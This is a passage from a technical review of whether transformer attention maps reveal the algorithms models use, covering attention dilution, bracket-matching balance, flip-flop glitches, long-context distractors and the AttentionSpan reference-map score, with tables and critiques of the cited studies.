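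### Images and beliefs

Similar failures occur in models that answer questions about images. These models divide an image into patches and attend to them much as they attend to words. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that contains the answer. In several families of models, the deeper layers attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. The mistakes included refusing to answer and naming things that weren't there. The paper suggests that the models rely too much on associations between words, or fail to use all the information in an image.

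To test whether the models could make better use of the regions they attended to, Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. For four of them, the researchers had to use an attention map from Qwen2.5-VL. The other four used their own attention and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Their attention therefore contained useful information about where the answer was, which they had not fully used the first time.

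Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested whether tightly focused attention predicts a correct answer. Across 3,090 questions and three models, the number of separate clusters in the attention map had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness. Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. The models needed information from those patches, but how focused their attention was did not predict whether they would use it correctly. The cluster count doesn't measure whether attention falls on the relevant region, so it is a weaker signal than the one in Liu and colleagues' study.

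*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice visual puzzles, such as mentally rotating a shape or folding a sheet of paper. On 200 puzzles, it measured how much of the final layer's attention fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. This share had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. When the model was right, the correct option received 0.24 of the attention and the other options averaged 0.16. When it was wrong, the option it chose received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

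Sinha and colleagues report an accuracy of only 35.7% on the quarter of puzzles where the model attended most to the correct option, compared with about 80% for people. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because the model solved 87 of the 200 puzzles (43.5%), and a positive correlation between attention to the correct option and accuracy should put the top quarter above that average. The correlation could arise because attending to the correct option helps a model choose it, or because a model that has already settled on an option attends to it while explaining the choice. Sinha and colleagues call such attention necessary but insufficient, though a correlation can't show that it is necessary.

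Nguyen and Salim (2026) found in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* that more attention to relevant words was correlated with more mistakes. They gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, even if X is false. The words of the claim are relevant because the answer could change if the question were about a different claim. The intended procedure is to compare the two claims, which doesn't require knowing whether X is true. But the models often checked the facts instead and answered no.

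For false claims, all ten models paid more attention to the claim on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. The difference was statistically significant in nine, and remained so after Nguyen and Salim controlled for the claim's length. This may be because the models were checking whether the claim was true. When their written reasoning consisted mainly of fact-checking, 25.1% of answers about false claims were right, compared with 75.8% otherwise. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" from 48.3% to 80.7%. So the models could do the task, but by default they often fact-checked the claim instead, which uses the same words.

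Nguyen and Salim also reduced attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, averaged over true and false claims, from 73.9% to 82.4%. The gain wasn't simply due to answering yes more often, because the model's ability to say whether a claim was true hardly changed. The other models improved little or not at all. In most of them, the extra attention may therefore accompany the fact-checking without causing the mistake.

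### How much is a matching map worth?

The value of an attention pattern as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the model were doing something else. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | intended algorithm) / P(pattern | shortcut)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 1 means the pattern hardly favours either explanation. The table starts from even odds between the intended algorithm and a single shortcut, and its probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

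| P(pattern), intended algorithm | P(pattern), shortcut | P(intended) if the pattern is present | P(intended) if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the shortcut also uses the relevant tokens and usually produces the same pattern. Seeing the pattern raises the probability of the intended algorithm only from 0.50 to 0.54, while not seeing it lowers the probability to 0.20. For example, a model that reverses strings of one fixed length using memorised pairs of positions should produce the same mirror diagonal as one that uses the general rule.

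The second row has the same pattern but a different shortcut, such as the alternative method for reversing strings without repeated letters. That method's bright cells lie one column to the right of the mirror diagonal, so seeing the diagonal itself is strong evidence against it. The same map can be strong evidence against one shortcut and almost none against another, so anyone who cites it should say which alternatives they have in mind.

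In the third row, the pattern is more common in models that use the shortcut than in correct models, which often lack it, perhaps because the information reaches them indirectly. Seeing the pattern then lowers the probability that a model runs the intended algorithm. Heavy attention to a false claim in Nguyen and Salim's study may be evidence of this kind, since it is more common when models answer wrongly.

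More maps don't necessarily help, because a model with memorised positions produces the same diagonal on every string of the length it was trained on. The tenth map therefore adds little to the first. If ten maps were independent, multiplying the ratio of 0.95 to 0.80 across them would give about 5.6 and raise the probability to 0.85.

Searching across heads for a match weakens the evidence further. If each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a 2% chance of showing the expected pattern for some unrelated reason, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would show it would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴, or about 0.95. Finding such a head would then be about as likely under the shortcut as under the intended algorithm, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

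## When does attention to irrelevant tokens cause errors?

Softmax attention puts some weight on every token a head can attend to, so even a transformer that correctly reverses "a b c d" attends a little to the wrong letters. Sometimes this is harmless, but in other cases the irrelevant tokens cause most of the errors. Gong's N-back models, for example, improved far more when he removed information about the other letters than when he sharpened attention to the target. Whether irrelevant tokens cause errors depends on what they add to a head's output and whether later layers respond to it.

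### Useful and stray contributions

Suppose only one token is relevant at some position, and a head reads it with weight aᵣ. If its value vector is vᵣ, the head's output is

o = aᵣvᵣ + Σ aⱼvⱼ

where the sum runs over the irrelevant tokens. A large aᵣ means that the head has found the relevant token. Stray attention is harmless if the sum doesn't change what later layers read from o, and this can be true whether aᵣ is large or small.

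In a simple case, each letter has its own direction among the value vectors, all of length 1, and the model writes the letter whose direction is strongest in o. A letter's strength is then the total weight on all its copies. If a head gives 0.6 to "d" and 0.1 each to "a", "b", "c" and the equals sign, the model writes "d". In a longer string, the model would still write "d" if the head gave it only 0.2 and spread the other 0.8 evenly over eight different letters. But if those eight tokens were all "c", the same weights would give "c" a strength of 0.8, and the model would write the wrong letter.

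Stray contributions can also be harmless for other reasons. An attention sink adds little because its value vector is close to zero. Other tokens may have value vectors that cancel, or that point in directions later layers ignore. If the sum of the stray contributions is the same on every input, later layers can learn to subtract it. But to run the algorithm on every valid input, a model needs the stray contributions to be harmless on all of them. For example, a model that reverses strings with a weight of 0.2 on the right letter might pass every test on strings of distinct letters but fail when one letter fills most of the string.

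### Brackets that cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when attention to irrelevant tokens is harmless for one task, which uses strings of nested brackets of several types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so "( [ ] )" is valid and "( [ ) ]" is not. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

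The usual procedure puts each opening bracket on a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears, so the bracket to close next is always on top. A reader would therefore expect the last position to attend to the last unmatched bracket, here "(". The matched pair "[ ]" is irrelevant because replacing it with "( )" doesn't change the answer.

Wen and colleagues analysed transformers with two layers, in which the first layer's output for a bracket depends only on its type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). The second layer has one head, and normalisation rescales the head's output to a standard length. Their balance condition concerns the scores that a closing bracket q gives to the two halves of a matched pair before the softmax:

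score(q, opening) − score(q, closing) = c

The number c can differ between types and depths of pair, but it must not depend on q, as long as at least one bracket is still open at q. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a constant difference means that the two weights always have the same ratio. The value vectors can then be set to cancel. Suppose the closing half always gets three times the weight of the opening half, and their value vectors are −v/3 and v. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the pair adds

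0.1v − 0.3v/3 = 0

and with weights of 0.06 and 0.02 it again adds nothing. If the ratio fell to 2 for some q, giving weights of 0.04 and 0.02, about 0.007v would remain.

Once the matched pairs cancel, the head's output depends only on the unclosed brackets and a marker at the start of the string. Wen and colleagues prove that a feed-forward network can compute from this output which bracket to close next. Their construction needs six feed-forward layers, more than the two in a standard transformer block.

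They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a transformer of this kind must satisfy the balance condition if it predicts as well as possible at every length. If a pair leaves a small remainder, inserting that pair repeatedly makes the total remainder grow relative to the contribution of the open brackets. After normalisation, the remainder eventually makes up nearly all of the output, which no longer shows which bracket is open. A second theorem shows that in models that are nearly optimal on strings of length N, the remainder is at most proportional to 1/N. An imbalance too small to matter in short strings can therefore cause errors in long ones.

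Uniform attention also satisfies the condition. Every token gets the same weight, so a matched pair cancels if its two brackets have opposite value vectors. The string "( [ ] [ ] [ ] [ ]" has ten tokens including its start marker, and each gets 10% of the attention. The 80% that goes to matched pairs therefore has no effect. The relevant bracket gets only 10%, but normalisation scales the remaining signal back up. The start marker matters because without it, a string and the same string written twice would have the same average. When Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, the models reached more than 99% accuracy. The attention maps of these models are the same for every string of a given length, so they contain no information about the brackets.

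With ordinary learned attention, training rarely produced the expected map. The models had two layers with one head each and were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training, but most of their second-layer maps did not pick out the last unmatched bracket. The pattern changed with the learning rate and the way the model represented positions.

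Wen and colleagues measured the variation by training each design from 40 random starting points and comparing the models' attention maps for one string of 16 brackets. They summed the squared differences between corresponding cells. The average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, against 2.85 for random maps, so two equally accurate models had maps almost as different as two random ones. When the researchers restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Most of the variation therefore seems to depend on what the first layer is free to pass on.

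These models were accurate on short strings but did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so their accuracy on short strings doesn't mean they had learned the correct algorithm. The proofs show that a correct model can have almost any attention map, and in the experiment, models that were accurate on short strings had very different maps.

To test whether balance matters in practice, Wen and colleagues measured the remainder that matched pairs left in each model. Models with larger remainders were less accurate on the longer strings. They then added a training penalty for differences between a model's outputs for a string and its outputs for the same string preceded by extra matched pairs. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. Because it acts on the outputs and not directly on the attention layer, other changes in the model may have contributed to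 the improvement. But a model that ignores matched pairs is closer to the intended algorithm, regardless of its attention map.

A copying task is a simpler case in which attention to irrelevant tokens does no harm. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to output each bracket of its input unchanged, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some heads attended only to closing brackets, a pattern unrelated to copying. The residual stream at each position already contains the bracket to be copied, so the model can give the right answer without those heads.

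### More tokens, less weight

Most irrelevant tokens don't come in pairs that cancel. The letters of a random string carry different information, and a head that reads them all produces a mixture. The usual defence is to give the relevant token a higher score. If its score exceeds the scores of n irrelevant tokens by a margin m, its weight is

aᵣ = eᵐ/(eᵐ + n)

| Margin | Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token |
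|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 94% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 9.6 | 1,000 | 94% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

With a margin of 5, a head puts nearly all its attention weight on the relevant token when there are ten distractors, but only a small share when there are a thousand. Each time the number of distractors grows a hundredfold, the margin must rise by about 4.6 to keep the relevant token's weight the same. A distractor that scores close to the relevant token does much more harm, as the last row shows. One distractor with the same score as the relevant token takes as much weight as about 148 distractors that score five lower.

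Real models can increase the margin only to a limited extent. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* argues that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary can only produce scores within fixed bounds, and measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the heads of two Gemma models. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. At the end of such a file, a head with a gap of 5.69 can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention, so a typical head can't single out one token in a text of this length. The largest gap in the smaller model was 14.78, which allows a weight above 99%.

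The same paper explains how dilution produces errors, with an argument that resembles the string full of "c"s. Suppose a model must find the highest rank in a set that contains one high item and many copies of a low one. The head's output is

aᵣv_high + (1 − aᵣ)v_low

As the set grows, aᵣ shrinks and the output approaches v_low, which is also the output for a set containing only low items. With limited numerical precision, the two outputs become identical at some size, so the model must be wrong about at least one of the two sets. This happens because the stray contributions all point in the same direction. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built model for the first-symbol task, the other value vectors are zero, so a tiny weight on the first symbol is enough at the lengths they tested.

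*Softmax is not Enough* trained a small network with one attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The training sets had up to 16 items. The table gives the network's accuracy on larger sets, with and without adaptive temperature, which sharpens the attention weights when they are spread out.

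| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

At the largest size, the network did hardly better than guessing. Dilution isn't the only reason, because the top priorities also get closer together as items are added. If the priorities of n items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the highest and second highest is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A small error in the scores can then put the wrong item first, and sharpening the weights would give that item even more weight. This may be why adaptive temperature helped so little here. It did better in a full language model, Gemma 2B, which improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, when fine-tuned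 with it.

A more thorough remedy is to replace softmax with α-entmax, which can ignore added tokens because it gives no weight to tokens that score below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the head may also discard relevant tokens, so *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* adds a version in which each head learns to adjust its sharpness to the input and its length. Trained on sequences of 64 tokens, this version still had 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a task that involved looking up values by key. Dilution is thus a property of softmax, not of attention in general. But a threshold does not help when an irrelevant token scores higher than the relevant one.

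### Remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies memory errors using the flip-flop task, in which irrelevant tokens compete with the relevant one for attention. A flip-flop string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instructions are "w" (write), "i" (ignore) and "r" (read), and the bit after a read must repeat the bit after the latest write. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the last 0 is correct because the only write stored a 0. The intended algorithm keeps one bit in memory and replaces it at each write. A transformer can do this with a head that attends to the latest write.

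The main models had six layers and 19 million parameters, and were trained on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". They appeared to make no mistakes on new strings of this kind. Liu and colleagues then tested them on strings with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the latest write may be hundreds of symbols back, and on strings with only 10%, where it is usually close. On both, the models made occasional, unpredictable mistakes, which the researchers call attention glitches. The error rate varied considerably between models that differed only in their random seeds, and even between stages of one training run.

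An LSTM, a recurrent network, made no mistakes in any of 100 runs, although it had only one layer and trained on a twentieth as many examples. When an attention head reads, it has to pick out the latest write from all the older ones. An LSTM doesn't, because it can overwrite its stored bit at each write.

Dilution can explain some mistakes on strings full of "ignore" instructions. It doesn't explain mistakes well on strings with few of them, where the right token is nearby but there are many other writes. On those strings, a head is more likely to be reading from the wrong write. Liu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, even a head that reads only from its highest-scoring position can select the wrong position unless its parameters satisfy an exact condition.

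Their attempts to sharpen attention fit this explanation. Penalising models during training for spreading their attention weights reduced errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them. The attention maps became easier to read, and one head closely matched the ideal pattern. But a sharpened head could also concentrate its attention on the wrong token. In one example, a head attended to an early write instead of the latest one. In "w 0 w 1 r", such a head would fetch 0 when the answer is 1. In "w 1 w 1 r", it would fetch the right bit from the wrong place. With random bits, about half of these misdirected reads cause no error, so the error rate understates how often the head departs from the intended algorithm.

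More varied training data helped most. When Liu and colleagues included both unusual kinds of strings in training, errors became much rarer, and 6 of 25 models made no detectable errors. So transformers can learn the task almost perfectly, but too many imperfect solutions fit the ordinary training data equally well. None of the other changes the researchers tried, across more than 10,000 models, reliably removed the glitches.

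### Close rivals in long texts

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) later looked for the same effect in large language models. They kept the input length fixed and varied only how closely the irrelevant passages resembled what the question asked for. Each input contained one passage with the answer. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on a related topic that didn't contain the answer, and the easy ones repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. In other runs, random Wikipedia passages replaced the easy distractors.

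If there are n distractors of equal length and a share p of them is hard, the weight on the right passage is roughly

aᵣ = 1/(1 + n(1 − p)e^(−m₁) + np·e^(−m₂))

where m₁ is the margin over easy distractors and m₂ the smaller margin over hard ones. With 100 distractors and margins of 5 and 1, replacing the first ten easy distractors with hard ones lowers the weight from 0.60 to 0.19. Replacing the other 90 lowers it only to 0.03. Once a few close rivals have taken most of the attention, there is little left to lose.

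Accuracy followed a similar curve in most of the models and datasets. On one set of questions with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10%. Gao and colleagues also found that hard distractors received scores close to those of the right passage in heads that specialise in retrieval. Removing hard distractors helped little unless nearly all of them were removed, and much of the benefit of filtering came from making the input shorter.

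The formula describes attention, and accuracy doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to attention. But the inputs all had the same length, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference between easy and hard distractors.

### Length or competition?

Even so, length itself might cause errors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems, inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens between the information and the question, and masked those tokens so that the models could attend only to the original problem. Only the distance between the information and the question had changed. The table shows the accuracy of two models without inserted tokens and with 30,000 masked ones.

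| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percentage points in every case. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone harms performance, and link this to earlier findings that training biases models towards certain positions. If they are right, a model can fail on long inputs without attending to any irrelevant tokens.

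A reply in November 2026 disputed the use of masking as a test of length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, used a retrieval task in which the input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and the model must give the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements of the same form, with nouns drawn from a list of 51. Liu also masked the neutral text. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, mostly at 32,000 tokens, were:

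| Text around the statement | Accuracy | Typical fall in the probability of the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96–99% | Almost none |
| Neutral, masked | 48–54% | By a factor of about 3 |
| Similar statements (8,000–32,000 tokens) | 11–21% | By a factor of about 17 at 8,000 tokens, rising to about 117 at 32,000 |

When the neutral text was random numbers, masking it lowered performance by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it at all. The masked tokens can't have distracted the model. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap in positions that masking creates, which models never encounter in training. A result from Du and colleagues also suggests that masking itself lowers performance. Llama's programming score fell by 50 points with masked tokens, but by only 19.4 with visible blank spaces.

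The reply is strongest for retrieval. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU, and accuracy again fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with nothing added, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text masked. Visible blank spaces reduced the score to 36.0%, so they are not a neutral filler either. Du and colleagues had also found losses with blank spaces when the information was right next to the question, so neither masking nor a long gap could have caused them. The cause might be length or the blank spaces themselves. It is similarly unclear why some small models, including those of Spiegel and colleagues, fail on longer strings, since longer inputs have both unfamiliar positions and more irrelevant tokens.

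Liu then compared how well input length and attention to the correct statement predicted failure, using 126,473 trials with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liu measured attention from the last position and averaged it over the eight heads that attended most to the statement when nothing else was in the input. Failure was measured as loss, the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the right code fell. Attention (as log(1/aᵣ)) explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. The main comparison used lengths from 512 to 2,048 tokens, a narrow range that limited how much length could explain. But attention also predicted loss far better than length did between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens in the two models tested at those lengths.

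In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention to the correct statement fell to about 0.35, roughly half its normal level, and then rose steeply. The letters example has a similar threshold, because the right letter can lose weight without causing an error until another letter overtakes it. An increase in stray attention therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less reliable.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun, such as a second code for the river. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100% without such a conflict and 25 to 52% with at least one. Statements that shared only the form of the correct one made almost no difference. But when an input gives two codes for the river, nothing in it indicates which is right, so these failures are weak evidence that irrelevant tokens disrupt a sound procedure.

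The conflicts may also account for much of the relation between attention and loss. When a head attends to the second code, it attends less to the first, and the model then outputs the second code, which Liu counts as an error. When there were no conflicts, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation in loss. Losses were small in those cases, so there was little variation to explain, but those are the cases where the other statements were irrelevant.

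Liu didn't test whether changing the attention weights would change the loss, so the results show that attention predicts these failures, not that it causes them. Earlier layers may already have favoured the wrong code, which could lower the later heads' attention to the right one. Gong's experiment, which removed information about the other letters from the models, is better evidence of a causal effect.

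## What can a reference attention map diagnose?

In several of the studies above, people marked the relevant words or image regions by hand. For a task with a known solution, a program can mark them instead. In Spiegel and colleagues' AttentionSpan benchmark, a solver program writes the correct answer to each problem one token at a time and records which earlier tokens each step requires. The record is a reference attention map, a table of zeros and ones with the same layout as the model's attention map.

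Comparing the two maps shows how much of the model's attention falls on the tokens the solver needed. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Spiegel and colleagues call this comparison "highly predictive of the models' reliability". In the July 2025 version, they add an experiment that changes the attention weights, and conclude from it that the "attention mechanism directly causes failures in extrapolation". The second claim is much stronger, because a score can predict errors without measuring what causes them.

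### The tasks

The first version has six tasks and the second has five. A generator produces as many problems as needed, each with a single right answer. The longer tests use inputs outside the training range.

| Task | What the model writes | Training range | Longer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | The string backwards | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers, last digit first | 1–4 digits each | 5–10 digits each |
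| Multiplication | The partial products, then their sum | 1–3 digits each | 4–6 digits each |
| Flip-flop | The bit stored in one of two registers | 10 commands | 11–100 commands |
| Value assignment | A string translated with a given table | 5 table entries, 5 symbols | 10–50 entries, 10–20 symbols |
| Successor | The numbers that follow a given one | Start at 1–90, 2–4 numbers | Start at 100–900, 5–6 numbers |

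The flip-flop task extends the one-bit memory task described earlier with a second register and a command that flips a stored bit.

Every character in a problem is a separate token. Language models normally merge common groups of characters into one token, and if a token contained both "c" and "d", the two letters would share a column in the map.

The main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained model on each task, with an instruction and some solved examples in the prompt. They also trained the same architecture from scratch, without instructions or examples. The second version added models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

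### How the score works

To get one attention map per problem, Spiegel and colleagues combine the maps of all layers by attention rollout, which ignores value vectors and inflates the first token's share. The Attn Score of a row is then the share of its attention that falls on marked tokens:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

Here R is the combined attention map, M is the reference map, i is the position from which the model predicts a token, and j runs over the positions it can read from. The final score is the average over rows.

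For the reversal "a b c d = d c b a", the reference map marks one letter in each of four rows. The table gives invented weights for R, with the marked cells in bold.

| About to write | a | b | c | d | = | d | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.10 | | | |
| c | 0.40 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | |
| b | 0.45 | **0.20** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
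| a | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The row scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60, averaging 0.40. The last row scores highest, but the first token also gets a large weight in the rows where it isn't needed, so it may be an attention sink. The average also doesn't show that in two of the four rows, the marked letter gets less attention than "a".

### Accuracy and attention

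In each cell of the next table, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the Attn Score, both in per cent and from the first version. (The second version also has a table for models trained from scratch, but its column for accuracy on longer inputs repeats the first version's attention scores for short ones.)

| Task | From scratch, training range | From scratch, longer | Fine-tuned, training range | Fine-tuned, longer |
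|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 5.2 / 5.8 | 0 / 2.5 | 95.8 / 8.4 | 53.8 / 4.5 |
| Addition | 9.4 / 17.1 | 0 / 8.9 | 96.9 / 13.8 | 1.6 / 7.8 |
| Multiplication | 18.0 / 13.0 | 0 / 8.3 | 86.0 / 4.3 | 0 / 2.6 |
| Flip-flop | 68.8 / 1.3 | 50.2 / 0.5 | 100 / 18.5 | 99.2 / 14.6 |
| Value assignment | 4.2 / 30.6 | 0 / 6.8 | 100 / 16.7 | 0 / 3.8 |
| Successor | 100 / 40.7 | 0 / 14.5 | 100 / 44.3 | 65.7 / 37.7 |

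The fine-tuned model did well on all six tasks when input lengths were within the training range. On longer inputs, it kept its accuracy on flip-flop, kept some of it on reversal and successor, and lost nearly all of it on the other three. Its Attn Score fell on every task. Spiegel and colleagues suggest that longer sequences may disperse attention, or that the model may fail to identify the key tokens.

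The Attn Score also fell on longer inputs in the models trained from scratch, most of which had never learned their task. The reversal model got about one in twenty short strings right, so it had no working procedure to break down on longer ones. Yet its score fell by more than half, a larger relative drop than in the fine-tuned model. The score can therefore fall on longer inputs even when a model had no learned algorithm to lose.

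A higher score also doesn't identify the better model. On addition, multiplication and value assignment, the model trained from scratch had a higher score within the training range than the fine-tuned model, but far lower accuracy. The most extreme case was value assignment, where the model trained from scratch put 30.6% of its attention on the marked tokens but was right 4.2% of the time, close to the 3% or so expected from guessing five bits at random. The fine-tuned model was always right with a score of 16.7%. Part of the difference in scores may come from the fine-tuned model's prompt, because its instruction and solved examples also take up attention. In that case, the score depends on the prompt as well as on what the model does with the problem.

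### How much attention would chance give?

An Attn Score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score if its attention were unrelated to the reference map. For reversal, a model that spread its attention evenly over the sequence would score 12.9% on five-letter strings, 6.7% on ten-letter strings and 1.4% on fifty-letter strings. The score falls as the sequence gets longer because each row still has only one marked letter.

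If all lengths from 11 to 50 are equally common, uniform attention would score 2.2% when averaged over letters and 2.7% when averaged over strings. The reversal model trained from scratch scored 2.5%, so on longer strings it gave the marked letter about as much attention as the average token. The fine-tuned model's 4.5% is more impressive, because its longer prompt lowers the score for uniform attention.

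Another control keeps the model's attention fixed and changes the reference map. *From Table to Cell* (2026) scores how much attention language models give to the table cells that people marked as necessary for answering a question. A model might score well by concentrating its attention on a few cells, whether or not they are the right ones. The paper tests for this by replacing the marked cells with equally many random ones, drawn from the whole table or shuffled within rows or columns, 50 times per question. The score would stay the same if it measured only how concentrated the attention was. The paper reports that the control rules out concentration as the explanation, though on a pilot of only 20 questions.

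Spiegel and colleagues do not describe such a control. For reversal, it would compare the attention weight on the marked letter with the weights on the other input letters in the same row, which keeps the length and the prompt the same.

Researchers could also choose a measure that doesn't shrink with length. In their study of questions about images, Liu and colleagues calculated, for each layer, the probability that a randomly chosen patch in the marked region gets more attention than one outside it. This probability is 0.5 when attention is unrelated to the marked region, however many patches the image has.

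### Right and wrong answers

Comparing a single model's correct and incorrect answers avoids differences in training and prompts. On longer reversals, Llama got 53.83% of strings right, compared with 95.83% within the training range. On average, the marked letter received 4.55% of Llama's attention when the model wrote the correct letter and 2.36% when it made a mistake. In an example from Spiegel and colleagues, the expected diagonal is complete for a short string but has gaps where the model goes wrong on a longer one. On the successor task, the score was 41.4% for correct answers and 36.9% for errors.

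Sequence length could produce a difference in this comparison. The first version says length doesn't compromise it because all the inputs are out-of-distribution, but those inputs have anywhere from 11 to 50 characters. Suppose half of the strings have 15 letters and half have 45. In the short strings, the Attn Score is 6% for every letter, right or wrong, and the model gets 1% of letters wrong. In the long ones, the score is 2% for every letter and the model gets 5% wrong. The average score is then about 3.0% for correct letters and 2.3% for errors, although attention is unrelated to mistakes at any given length. Llama's difference is larger than this, so length may not explain all of it. Comparing strings of equal length would show whether it does. Alternatively, a regression could include length as a variable, as Nguyen and Salim did.

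In other models the difference almost disappears. On value assignment, Qwen's score was 1.27% for correct tokens and 1.20% for errors. With enough tokens, this difference could be statistically significant, but it would hardly help predict whether a particular token was wrong. One reason for the small difference may be that the answers are bits, so a model that looks up the wrong table entry still writes the right bit about half the time. Some of the correct tokens therefore come from wrong lookups.

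Scores also can't be compared between models. On the same task, Gemma's score was 4.91% when it made a mistake, whereas Llama's was 3.33% when it was right. A threshold of 4% would class a typical mistake by Gemma as reliable and a typical correct answer by Llama as unreliable.

The flip-flop task produced the opposite of the expected pattern. In the first version, the average score was 0.195 for correct answers and 0.383 for errors, so the model attended more to the marked tokens when it was wrong. Spiegel and colleagues interpret this as a different kind of error, in which the model finds the relevant tokens but makes a mistake later.

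That conclusion rests on very few mistakes, just four if the flip-flop test had 496 problems and the accuracy was 99.2%. The first version's other non-zero accuracies on longer inputs all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 496 (267 for reversal, for example). The overall score on longer flip-flop inputs, 0.146, is also lower than both the average for correct answers and the average for errors, which is impossible if all three averages cover the same answers and weight them equally. The second version's table of right and wrong answers omits the flip-flop task.

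### Adding attention by hand

In the second version, Spiegel and colleagues test whether missing attention causes the errors. They select the heads that attend most to the marked tokens and, while the model solves a problem, add a constant, typically between 0.3 and 2.0, to these heads' attention weights on those tokens. This raises accuracy on longer inputs by up to 90 percentage points.

This experiment is much better evidence than a correlation because it changes the attention and observes the answer. The problems are the same before and after, so differences in length can't explain the result. It also shows that the models can often use the information once they have it. Gong's N-back models, by contrast, gained little from sharper attention to the target.

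The cause of the gain is less clear. Suppose a head gives the relevant letter a weight of 0.05. Adding 1.0 raises this to 1.05, and the head's weights now sum to 2. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would make the letter's weight about 0.53. Spiegel and colleagues describe no rescaling, so the total weight in the head's output is also larger than it could normally be. Softmax never gives a token a weight above 1, so adding 2.0 gives the relevant token more than twice the largest weight it could normally receive.

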